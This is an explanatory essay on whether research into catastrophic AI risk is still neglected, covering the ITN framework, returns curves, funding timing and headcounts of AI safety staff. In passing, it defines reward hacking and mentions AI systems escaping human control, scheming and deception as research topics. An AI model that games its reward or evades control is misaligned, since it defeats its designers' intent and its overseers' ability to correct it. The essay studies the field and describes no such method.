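# Measuring when catastrophic AI risk research stops being neglected

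## What it means for a research area to be neglected

Neglectedness measures how little money and work already go into a problem. The idea belongs to effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charities who try to find where money or effort does the most good. The argument is that the first people to work on a problem tend to pick the easiest and most valuable tasks, so a newcomer usually achieves more in an empty field than in a crowded one. For about a decade, one of the movement's standard examples of an empty field has been research on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as very capable systems escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. That field now has its own institutes, its own funders and a visible share of the big AI conferences. Many people still call it neglected, but they don't all mean the same thing.

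### The framework and its formula

Neglectedness is usually discussed alongside importance and tractability, and the three together are called the ITN framework. Importance is the size of the problem, and tractability is how readily extra resources produce progress on it. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, according to the *ITN framework* entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. GiveWell Labs later became the foundation Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a version that defines the three factors as quantities that can be multiplied together, and the career advice charity 80,000 Hours adopted it.

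What a donor or a job-seeker wants to know is how much good one extra unit of resources would do, where a unit might be a dollar or a year of one person's work. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three parts:

good done per extra unit = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra unit)

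80,000 Hours calls the three bracketed terms in the formula scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is 1 divided by the total resources already going to the problem. For example, one more person raises the total by 0.2% if 500 people already work on the problem, and by 0.02% if 5,000 do.

The intermediate units cancel, so the equation is true whatever the numbers are. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, noted that under idealised definitions the product is the expected value, but the factors are then no longer the rough rules of thumb that people use. The last bracket, neglectedness, shrinks whenever somebody joins the field, but the value of the next person falls in proportion only if scale and solvability stay the same. People usually assume they do, which amounts to assuming logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources produces the same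 amount of progress. Some critics, for example in the essay *Against neglectedness*, think this assumption gives neglectedness too much weight.

To compare problems, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem with $100 million a year or 1,000 full-time staff gets 6 for neglectedness, and one with $1 billion or 10,000 staff gets 4. A higher score means a less crowded problem, although the column is headed "Crowdedness Score". If money and staff give different scores, the lower one counts. A field that grows tenfold therefore loses two points for neglectedness, but it gains two for scale if the problem turns out to be ten times as big as people had thought.

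### Three meanings of "neglected"

In the simplest sense, a problem is neglected when few people or dollars go to it in absolute terms. Lead poisoning, for example, kills more than 1.5 million people a year, yet it attracted only about $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding before 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025). Coefficient Giving then launched a fund that spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling the earlier rate. By the formula, the neglectedness of lead poisoning fell by more than two-thirds in about a year.

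People also call a problem neglected when it gets less support than it deserves. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, looked for opportunities that "receive little support relative to their importance". Tuberculosis research can be neglected in this sense even though it gets about $800 million a year. Coefficient Giving points out that cancer research gets over $80 billion, about a hundred times as much, while cancer causes only about eight times as many deaths. Cancer research therefore gets roughly twelve times as much money per death.

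This second meaning is difficult to apply because it needs a standard for what a problem deserves, and almost any cause looks neglected by some standard. The essay *Everything is neglected* argues that nearly every cause gets less than an ideal world would spend on it, and that nearly every cause can be compared with something that gets more money, such as the ice cream on which Americans spend $15 billion a year. It proposes comparing a cause only with the alternatives that a donor is really choosing between. One reader replied that climate change has had far more input than AI safety, but that it is unclear whether it has had more in proportion to what it needs.

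The third claim is about marginal value, the good that one more dollar or researcher would do given everything already in place. Marginal value should decide where the next dollar goes. The amount a problem already receives and the gap between one's own concern for it and society's are easier to measure, and Oesterheld suspects that most people rely on them in practice. But he thinks they matter only as proxies for marginal value, and that it is hard to infer marginal value from them.

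Sometimes the proxy fails because people avoid a field for a good reason. Few institutes work directly on the causes of ageing, for example, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, such as most of society giving little weight to future generations. The proxy can also fail in the other direction. Coefficient Giving says that it does not require a cause to be neglected, because crowded areas can still contain good openings.

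A hypothetical example shows how much the three meanings can differ. Suppose a fungus attacks the wheat of one province, and 20 people study it, so one more researcher is a 5% increase. Each 1% increase in staff solves 0.1% of the problem, and each 1% of the problem solved saves $1 million of harvest. The extra researcher is then worth $500,000. Ten years later, 2,000 people study the fungus, so one more is only a 0.05% increase. By then the fungus has spread across a continent, and each 1% of the problem solved saves $200 million. If solvability has not changed, the extra researcher is worth $1 million, twice as much as at the start, although the field is a hundred times as large.

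Now suppose 10,000 people study another wheat disease that does the same damage. By that standard, the fungus still has only a fifth of the researchers it should. Suppose also that all further progress depends on field trials and every trial plot is taken, so a 1% increase in staff solves only 0.001% of the problem. The next researcher is then worth $10,000. The field would still be understaffed compared with the other disease, but hiring more people would achieve almost nothing until more plots were available.

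Arguments about AI risk easily shift between these meanings. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, the charity's current profile of the problem, still describes the work as neglected. It compares the number of people in the field with the staff of a single conservation charity, and cites a 2023 survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The comparison concerns the field's absolute size and the survey concerns the priority it deserves, but neither is evidence about what one more researcher would add. It is clearer to use "neglectedness" only for the quantity of resources, with "crowdedness" as its opposite, and to call the benefit of adding more resources "marginal value".

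### The field and its boundary

*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw artificial general intelligence as a threat to human survival. It credits the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning that worry into a technical agenda. One of that paper's five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues attribute the community's growth to career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed stressed in a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that its members had also spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Governments got involved later and less steadily.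 Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But at the follow-up in Paris in early 2025, Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, US vice president JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

The field has spread so widely that it is hard to define its boundaries. The AI safety research relevant to catastrophic risk is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. That harm might come from misalignment (a system pursues goals its developers did not intend), misuse (a person uses a system to do great damage), or loss of control (people can no longer correct or stop a system). The work includes research on governance and experiments on models, such as interpretability, which tries to understand how a model computes its answers.

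Many researchers draw the boundary of AI safety elsewhere. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus in practice about what belongs to the field. They describe a "Safety Conception", which includes any project aimed at reducing harm from AI, and a "Catastrophic Conception", which covers only or mainly catastrophic harm from future systems. Only the first includes research on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. They favour it because it treats related work as continuous and makes people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

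Scale and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem, and 80,000 Hours warns that using a different definition for each will distort the result. Someone who rates scale by the risk of human extinction can't count every paper on biased hiring software as work on that problem. Counting only people who call themselves AI safety researchers would also miss anyone making progress on the same danger under another name.

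Which papers count as safety research depends heavily on the definition used. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort papers from ten conferences, with a narrow definition of safety based on the safety policies of leading AI developers. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27.3% fell into Silva and Oduro's safety class. Most of the rest were classified as general machine learning or as work on the reliability of ordinary models. The two teams disagreed because Roytburg and Miller had followed a broader agenda that includes robustness and the verification of ordinary systems, not because either team made a mistake.

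Estimates of safety's total share of research also differ. Silva and Oduro put safety at 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025, while *Brainrot* (2026) puts it at about 12% for that year at leading AI conferences. The second estimate is nearly twice the first, which is a large difference for a figure that people quote as a fact about the field. Definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of conferences also differ somewhat.

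Even a count limited to safety research can hide how little of it addresses catastrophic risk. Of the 2,182 papers from 2020 to 2025 that Silva and Oduro confirmed as safety research, 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, control of untrusted models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. They treat those 28 as the field's research on catastrophic risk. That seems too strict. It leaves out 113 papers on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and much of the field's work has never gone through academic conferences.

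Commercial and academic work also makes it harder to decide what counts as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, appears in 80,000 Hours' list of technical safety approaches, but companies also use it to fine-tune most leading models. It is therefore unclear whether an engineer who uses it to improve a product is doing safety research. 80,000 Hours would call this indirect effort. It usually leaves such effort out of the count and lowers the solvability score instead, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

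The essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* takes the opposite approach and adds overlapping university research to the total, which makes the field look less neglected. One commenter accepted this as literally true but doubted that it mattered, since almost any field looks less neglected when related research is counted. Either method can work if analysts apply it consistently, but adding indirect effort to the total and also lowering the solvability estimate because of it counts that effort twice.

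### What a good indicator has to do

We cannot directly measure the marginal value of more research, so we have to judge whether the field is still neglected using proxies, such as the numbers of researchers, grants, papers and solved problems. Four questions help separate the useful proxies from the rest.

A headcount may not track the marginal value of research. In the wheat example, it would have risen a hundredfold while the value of the next researcher doubled, and it would not have changed when the trial plots ran out. Oesterheld's warning applies to every measure of this kind, because the curve relating resources already invested to the value of the next dollar differs in scale and shape from cause to cause. The same total can therefore correspond to different marginal values in different fields.

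Indicators tend to be harder to measure the closer they get to marginal value, and they usually rest more on somebody's judgement. People can count staff and dollars, at least roughly. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score because it involves predicting the future. Coefficient Giving has come to put somewhat less weight on tractability, partly because it is difficult to assess over the medium term.

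A motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing just by redefining it, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. An organisation that is raising money benefits if few people seem to work in its field, while a company under criticism benefits if its safety effort looks large. A field's measured size can also grow without dishonesty or new work, because researchers can relabel what they already do when a new term attracts funding.

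A useful measure of neglectedness must give warning before a field becomes crowded. Papers appear after the work, and the work comes after the grant, so a measure based on papers may reveal crowding too late to guide funding. 80,000 Hours has no general method for problems that will receive much more effort in future than they do now, as happens in a fast-growing field. Coefficient Giving makes a multi-year commitment when it opens a fund, so it needs to anticipate crowding before then. Similarly, a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 needs to know what the field will be short of in 2032.

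## Theory: how the value of extra work changes as a field grows

We can infer marginal value from a budget or headcount only if we know how results depend on resources. Economists describe that dependence with a returns curve, which plots total results against total resources. The slope at any point is the value of one more unit of resources. Arguments about neglectedness are often about the shape of this curve.

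### The law of logarithmic returns

The usual default is a logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed it for any area that contains many disparate problems, such as a research field or a programme of lobbying. If B is the total benefit from work in the area and R is the total resources people have put in, then

B = k ln R + constant

where ln is the natural logarithm and k reflects how much the area has to offer. The slope of this curve is k/R, so marginal value falls in exact proportion to the total. Every doubling of R adds about 0.69k. Cotton-Barratt calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one: a good first approximation over a reasonable range.

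The budgets of many fields grow exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. Under this law, such a field makes progress at a constant rate, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research that grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade. Each 3% increase in resources then adds 0.6 months. A doubling, which takes about 23 years at that rate, adds about 14 months. The next doubling adds another 14 months but requires twice as many additional resources.

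To see why a field might behave like this, suppose it contains ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take ten years each and ten that take a hundred. If people start with the easiest, the first ten problems take 10 researcher-years altogether, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000, so each batch of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before. The argument works only if difficulties range fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and the benefit of solving a problem has little to do with its difficulty. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because the curve would then jump at that discovery.

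In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt compared ways of choosing problems, since researchers don't know exactly which ones are easy. People who know both the costs and the benefits will start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and the curve is still roughly logarithmic as long as benefits vary less than costs. People who know neither might divide their effort equally among all the problems, and returns then fall more slowly. He simulated this case with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided marginal value by 1.4, compared with 2 for a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems, it divided marginal value by 1.9. The difference arises because effort becomes concentrated on a shrinking list of unsolved problems. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since work on a field usually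 raises new questions.

The logarithmic approximation is least reliable when a field is new and when it approaches saturation. Returns may be higher than logarithmic at the start and lower near the end, when few problems remain, easy or hard.

### The historical evidence

In his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher deduced that returns to science must be logarithmic from the observation that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. He explained this by the limits of scientific instruments, which Cotton-Barratt thinks can account for only some fields. Cotton-Barratt derived the same law from his model before he knew of Rescher's work, which gives the idea some independent support.

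The observation is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on someone's judgment of which discoveries are first-rate. If historians pick a similar number of highlights from every decade, progress will look linear whatever really happened. A steady rate of output can also have causes other than a shortage of easy discoveries. Cotton-Barratt cites the roughly constant number of new drugs approved in the United States each year despite exponentially growing resources, but he concedes that such a shortage may not be the whole explanation.

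Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the idea on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people working in each field. The logarithmic law fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, when a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, B = k√R and marginal value is k/(2√R), so the value of the next unit halves when the field quadruples in size.

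Wagner-Döbler's other results make it harder to infer a field's position from its output. The relationship between manpower and first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly, which suggests that progress comes in cycles, so a few unproductive years need not mean that a field is running out of problems. Returns also depended on what he counted. New formulas and theorems showed constant or even increasing returns, and only the best work took steadily more manpower per contribution. Cotton-Barratt notes that even the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor proxy for progress.

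AI safety has been an organised field for little more than a decade, so the square-root curve could plausibly apply to it. But we can't tell from the nineteenth-century data when a modern field, which grows much faster, stops being young.

### From $100 million to $1 billion a year

The two curves give very different results for a field that grows tenfold. Suppose annual spending, treated for now as R, rises from $100 million to $1 billion. The table shows the marginal value at $1 billion as a percentage of the marginal value at $100 million.

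| Returns curve | k unchanged | k triples | Rise in k that would cancel the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10% | 30% | 10 times |
| Square-root | 32% | 95% | 3.2 times |

*Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on increasing and diminishing returns, treats k as the problem's scale multiplied by its tractability. Either could triple. People might come to think a catastrophe is three times as likely as they had believed, or better access to AI models might make each experiment three times as informative. If spending rose tenfold, either change alone would leave the next dollar worth almost as much as before on the square-root curve. If both happened, k would rise ninefold, and marginal value would be 90% of its old level even on the logarithmic curve. A tenfold rise in spending is therefore weak evidence that marginal value has collapsed unless we also know what happened to k.

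Using annual spending as R also exaggerates how fast marginal value falls. Easy problems run out as people solve them, so R should be closer to cumulative spending. Suppose a field had spent $100 million a year for ten years before its budget jumped to $1 billion a year. After one year at the new rate, cumulative spending would have doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion, and marginal value on the logarithmic curve would have halved. A 90% fall would take nine years at that rate. The two measures agree only when a field has grown at a constant percentage rate for a long time. A sudden surge of money can also strain a field in ways the formula doesn't capture, for example if there are too few experienced supervisors.

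### When other funders know what they are doing

Suppose two causes look equally important and tractable to a donor, but one gets $10 million a year and the other gets $100 million. On a logarithmic curve, the donor would expect the smaller cause to offer ten times as much value per extra dollar. But other funders may have noticed something the donor missed. If they share the donor's aims and always move money to where it does the most good, both causes will end up offering the same marginal value. The tenfold difference in spending then reflects a tenfold difference in k and doesn't show which cause should get the next dollar. Causes with no funding would tend to be the worst, because informed funders would have had a reason not to fund them.

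A model from the Effective Altruism Forum formalizes this. The impact of a cause is its quality multiplied by the logarithm of its resources, and its quality is the sum of a part the donor can see and a part the donor can't. Marginal value is therefore quality divided by resources. If other people's spending is unrelated to the hidden part, expected marginal value is the visible quality multiplied by neglectedness, as the standard framework assumes. If other people can partly see what the donor can't, a small budget is evidence of lower hidden quality, so expected marginal value rises more slowly with neglectedness. If they see everything and share the donor's values, expected marginal value doesn't rise with neglectedness at all.

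Few funders come close to that extreme. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024) observes that many foundations choose causes because of their founders' existing commitments to particular issues, places or institutions. But she also describes how Open Philanthropy tried to equalise marginal returns across its global health and wellbeing portfolio, so at least one large funder attempts what the objection supposes.

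The objection is weaker when a cause lacks money because other funders have different values. Neglectedness is therefore more useful for comparing AI safety with causes that appeal to different donors than for comparing two research agendas that depend on the same few grantmakers, who have presumably looked at both. The objection also applies to changes over time. Informed funders may increase a field's budget tenfold because they have learned that k is higher than they thought, in which case the growth is partly a sign of value.

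### Problems that pay only when solved

The logarithmic curve fits only if partial progress has some value, but work on some problems brings almost no benefit until they are fully solved. A method for controlling a dangerous AI system might be of little use if the system can still get around it. Broi makes a similar point about political reform in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, saying that effort may achieve nothing until it reaches a critical mass.

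Broi imagines two donors who each choose between a modest project and an ambitious one. If both back the ambitious project, they achieve 2 units of good, and if both back the modest one, they achieve 1. If each backs a different project, the ambitious one fails and the modest one yields 0.6. A donor who looks only at what one contribution can do alone will choose the modest project, and two such donors will do half the good they could have done.

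Broi also gives the main reply, which is that people rarely know where the threshold lies. They have to work with expected returns, which can diminish smoothly even if the actual benefit arrives all at once. Suppose solving a problem will cost between $10 million and $10 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Viewed from the start, raising total spending from $10 million to $100 million has a one-in-three chance of solving the problem, and so does raising it from $100 million to $1 billion, so expected returns are logarithmic. The chance that one particular extra million solves the problem falls from about 0.14% when total spending is around $100 million to about 0.014% when it is around $1 billion.

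Those chances change if the money has been spent and the problem remains unsolved, because the cheaper possibilities are ruled out. They become about 0.22% at $100 million and 0.043% at $1 billion, so marginal value falls fivefold instead of tenfold. Failure so far suggests that the problem is hard, but it also means that the cost of solving it lies in the remaining range. The reply is weaker when people know that the threshold is far away, because early money then matters mainly if it attracts the rest of the funding needed.

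### Increasing returns at first

Even when partial progress counts, early work can be less productive than later work. In an essay criticising neglectedness as a universal measure, Feng argues that most causes follow an S-shaped curve. Marginal value is low in a lag phase, rises in a growth phase and falls in maturity. Large upfront costs, learning from experience and network effects can produce this pattern. Feng's example is solar power, which attracts enormous investment but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. More investment helps build the storage and grid connections that make existing solar panels more useful.

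There is some evidence of increasing returns within science. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data from German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns over part of the range of group sizes, so at least some of the groups would have benefited from growing. However, this is evidence about the size of groups, and a field whose groups are all too small could still gain little from adding another group.

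Always funding whatever has the highest marginal value today can fail when returns follow an S-shaped curve. *Concave and convex altruism* points out that a project with high startup costs may look worthless at first and later overtake every alternative, so a donor who follows this rule never funds it. Donors should usually spread their money when returns are diminishing, but when returns are increasing they should concentrate it and coordinate with each other.

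But an S-shaped curve in a model does not guarantee that later dollars are worth more than earlier ones. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who buys safety research and influence over AI developers. Both increase preparedness, and the probability of a good outcome is an S-shaped function of preparedness. With the baseline starting budget of $4 billion, the discounted probability of success was 0.317. It was 0.044 with $40 million, 0.092 with $400 million and 0.668 with $40 billion.

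On a logarithmic curve, each of those tenfold increases would add the same amount, but here the gains grow from about 0.05 to 0.23 to 0.35. But each increase also adds ten times as many dollars as the one before, so the average value of an added dollar still falls, first by a factor of about two and then by a factor of about six. All the inputs are Cook and Corlouer's guesses, and the result is useful mainly as an example of how returns can diminish throughout, but much more slowly than under the logarithmic rule.

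### The scale and shape of the curve

Oesterheld's warning that causes have curves of different scales and shapes applies to every model here. Scale is roughly the amount of money a field can absorb before its easy tasks begin to run short. Call that amount s, and suppose marginal value is proportional to 1/(s + R), where R is the field's budget. If s is $10 million, growth in R from $100 million to $1 billion reduces marginal value by 89%. If s is $5 billion, the same growth reduces it by only 15%. Researchers can't determine s from the budget alone. Some critics of the neglectedness framework argue that larger problems contain more tasks at every level of difficulty, which would mean a larger s in this formula.

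The shape of the curve depends on how many opportunities exist at each level of quality. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this relationship for a funder who takes the best opportunities first. The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will still make a grant. If halving the bar doubles how much the funder can spend, returns are logarithmic. If halving it quadruples that amount, returns follow the square-root law. Marginal value therefore declines slowly when there are many slightly worse projects to fund.

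In 2021, Open Philanthropy modelled the returns to GiveWell's spending with marginal value proportional to R^−0.375, a flatter curve than the square-root law. On this curve, a tenfold rise in spending would reduce marginal value to 42% of its starting level, but tripling k would more than offset this. Open Philanthropy later said that it tends to assume logarithmic returns by default for grantmaking in general.

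Discussing that analysis, Cotton-Barratt suggested that research and the funding of research may follow different curves. He still leaned towards his original assumption about the difficulty of important breakthroughs. But a funder who advertises available money may find a lot of mediocre research to pay for, so the curve for grants could have a long, shallow tail. He added that once others have taken the best opportunities, the best of the rest may all be about equally good. A grantmaker in that position could spend much more without lowering its standards, but this wouldn't show that the field had been uncrowded all along.

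### What a deadline changes

The curves so far leave out timing. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) adds it for the case where we don't know when we will need the solution. R then becomes total spending up to the date the solution is needed, including future spending. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year. It will spend about $20 billion more in time if powerful AI is 20 years away, but only $5 billion if it is five years away. Ignoring past spending, an extra dollar is worth four times as much in the second case, even though today's budget is the same.

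Cotton-Barratt used guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at it arriving in 20 to 70 years. By the median guesses, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and the later scenario would receive ten times the total resources. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was estimated to be about three times as valuable.

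In a second version of the model, work attracts further work, so a 1% increase today leaves the total 1% higher permanently. With the median guesses, this made work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. People's guesses varied so much that using a different person's could reverse the conclusion.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, called this serial depth and compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Suppose a safety method needs four stages of two years each, and powerful AI will arrive in eight years. If the work is funded now, there is just enough time for all four stages. If it starts in three years, no amount of money will be enough, because extra researchers can't do the fourth stage before the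 third is complete. The marginal value of that work will then have fallen to zero, even if hardly anyone is working on it.

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other reasons for early work, noting that business examples involve delays of a couple of years at most. He also gave a strong reason to wait, which is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what will help. He thought specific research done decades early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. At the time, the median expert in one survey expected a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, about 26 years away.

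The case for waiting is weaker now. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, only 12 years ahead, with about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. But his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks people already working on AI risk may be focusing too much on early arrival, because slow projects such as doctorates, books and new research fields can be very valuable if they have time to produce results.

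Models that convert an expected AI arrival date into a spending rate give very different answers. Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend roughly 25% to 35% of their capital each year if the median arrival date is 2030, and 5% to 15% if it is 2050. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used a similar model and found that the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with early arrival. Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if progress becomes more expensive as research accumulates, because a few people have to solve a few remaining problems. The best spending rate rose, but they could not yet explain why. The two models disagree too much for funders to rely on either for a precise rate.

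### How saturation would appear

If returns are logarithmic, extra work never stops adding results. When the budget grows by a constant percentage each year, the field should produce important results at a constant yearly rate, with fewer results per dollar over time. Constant output from a growing field is therefore normal. A decline in yearly output that lasts several years while the budget is still growing is a warning sign, because it would suggest that the field is running out of problems.

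In a young field on a square-root curve, yearly output should grow at about half the percentage rate of the budget. If output levels off while the budget keeps rising at the same rate, the field has probably matured, and each further increase in size will reduce marginal value more than before.

An S-shaped curve requires a longer record because results per dollar first rise and then fall. The same figure can come from a field that is just getting started or one past its peak, and only the trend distinguishes them. When work on a problem has value only once the problem is solved, even a good record of partial results may be little help, so it is more useful to list the pieces a solution needs and check which exist.

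If funders are well informed and share the same aims, the size of their AI safety budget is almost uninformative about saturation, and the better evidence is where they send new money. If the field were saturated, a funder with a growing total budget would send the increase to other causes, because the next AI safety grant would no longer be better than the alternatives.

These changes are likely to be gradual. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) gives several reasons. Opportunities usually vary continuously in quality, and nobody knows exactly where the limit is. An organisation with more money than it can use this year can also save the rest or hire people who will expand its work later. A grantmaker who waits for money to suddenly stop being useful will probably wait too long.

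A deadline can reduce the value of slow work without affecting quick work. As the expected date approaches, funders may shift from five-year projects to six-month ones. Long projects would then become rare because they could no longer finish in time, and counting them would make long-term research look more neglected just as extra work on it lost its value.

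## Headcounts of people working on AI safety

Using the returns curves requires a figure for the resources already in a field, and the easiest to collect is the number of people who work in it. Stephen McAleese published the most widely used counts for AI safety in 2022 and September 2025. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

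The second count comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in which McAleese (2025) listed every organisation he could find and estimated how many FTEs each had. He searched with Google and an AI search tool, then checked staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. He describes the final figure for each organisation as "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 entries, 67 of them still active. They range from the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, and the AI company Anthropic, with 40, down to single researchers. A second list covers 49 organisations that work on governance, policy or advocacy, including the European AI Office.

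| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The growth rates in the table follow from the two totals in each row. The exact technical figure for 2025 is 604, which McAleese corrected from 620 after readers pointed out mistakes. His 2022 model had predicted 484, so the field grew faster than he expected.

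The non-technical side grew fastest. The number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from the 45 McAleese found in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. Some of that increase may be relabelling, since researchers choose those interests themselves.

### Why the fitted growth rate is lower

McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025, which gives growth of 21% a year, compared with 26% from the two totals. One reason for the lower rate is that he estimated earlier years by assuming every organisation had its 2025 staff from the year it opened. Google DeepMind has 30 FTEs on the list and opened in 2010, so his model has 30 safety researchers there in 2010. This makes the early field look too big and its later growth too slow. For 2015 the model shows about 50 technical FTEs, most of them at DeepMind. A reader who was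 around at the time remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

The shortcut also distorts recent growth. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, but McAleese counted 300 in 2022. Starting from 386, technical staff grew by 16% a year, all of it from new organisations, because the model leaves out hiring at existing ones. The 26% figure compares a shorter list with a longer one, so part of the increase comes from groups that McAleese missed the first time. The true rate may well lie between 16% and 26%, but it could be higher if the 2025 list also missed many new groups.

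Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised his estimates for past years upward. In his 2022 post, he estimated that the technical field had under 50 people in 2016, but in his 2025 post he estimated over 100. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, and that the true number might therefore be 50% to 100% higher than his current count. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But McAleese also changed his model between the two posts. The old one assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, which gives lower figures for the past. This makes the revisions weaker evidence of an undercount.

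The latest year is the hardest to judge. One reader thought the 2025 figures looked like the top of an S-curve, which would suggest that the field had stopped growing quickly. McAleese replied that the data ended in September. Searchers are also most likely to miss new organisations, so growth in the last year listed will usually look slower than it was. A drop in hiring is therefore hard to trust as a sign of saturation until a year or two has passed.

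### Who the list leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics work on the same problems without using the label or belonging to such a group. The count also left out most Chinese research groups, and it gave the researcher's own centre 10 technical FTEs when he put the figure at about 18. McAleese accepted the main point. His example was someone who identifies as a language model researcher and splits the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, and so contributes to the field without appearing in the count.

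The list also overcounts some staff. It includes 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also studies the ethics and culture of AI. One of the centre's researchers guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very powerful AI, and expected the same problem with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the staff at those two would remove 30 FTEs, which is less than 3% of the total and probably a much smaller error than leaving out the missing academics.

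80,000 Hours also thinks 1,100 is probably an undercount, for the same reason. It estimates that "a few thousand" people now work on major risks from AI, up from about 300 in 2022, though not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. The charity's neglectedness scale assigns two points to a tenfold difference, so 300 people would score about 7 and 1,100 about 6. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the score is about 5. Choosing the broader count lowers the score by about as much as the growth from 300 to 1,100 did.

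### Safety staff inside the AI companies

McAleese's figures for the largest AI companies surprised several readers. Across both lists, he gave Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 25, and he left out Elon Musk's xAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's technical safety team alone had more than 40 people, while McAleese had listed 30. McAleese explained that he had estimated the size of some of these teams from their research agendas and publications, and acknowledged that this could miss many staff who work on safety only some of the time.

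Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) published a much larger estimate, which she called rough, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

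Olson's figure for OpenAI is eight times McAleese's. Six months of hiring can hardly explain that, so the two must have counted different kinds of work. Mentat criticises the column for not defining what it measures. A team that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice may count as safety staff in one tally and as product staff in another. Replacing McAleese's 105 for these companies with Olson's 373 would raise McAleese's total for the whole field from about 1,100 to about 1,370.

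Olson's figures imply that safety staff are 3.4% of the workforce, or one person for every 28 others. Those 28 include lawyers, salespeople and recruiters, so the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers, who make the systems more powerful, must be less lopsided. The 3.4% figure leaves out everyone who studies safety at a university, a government institute or a charity.

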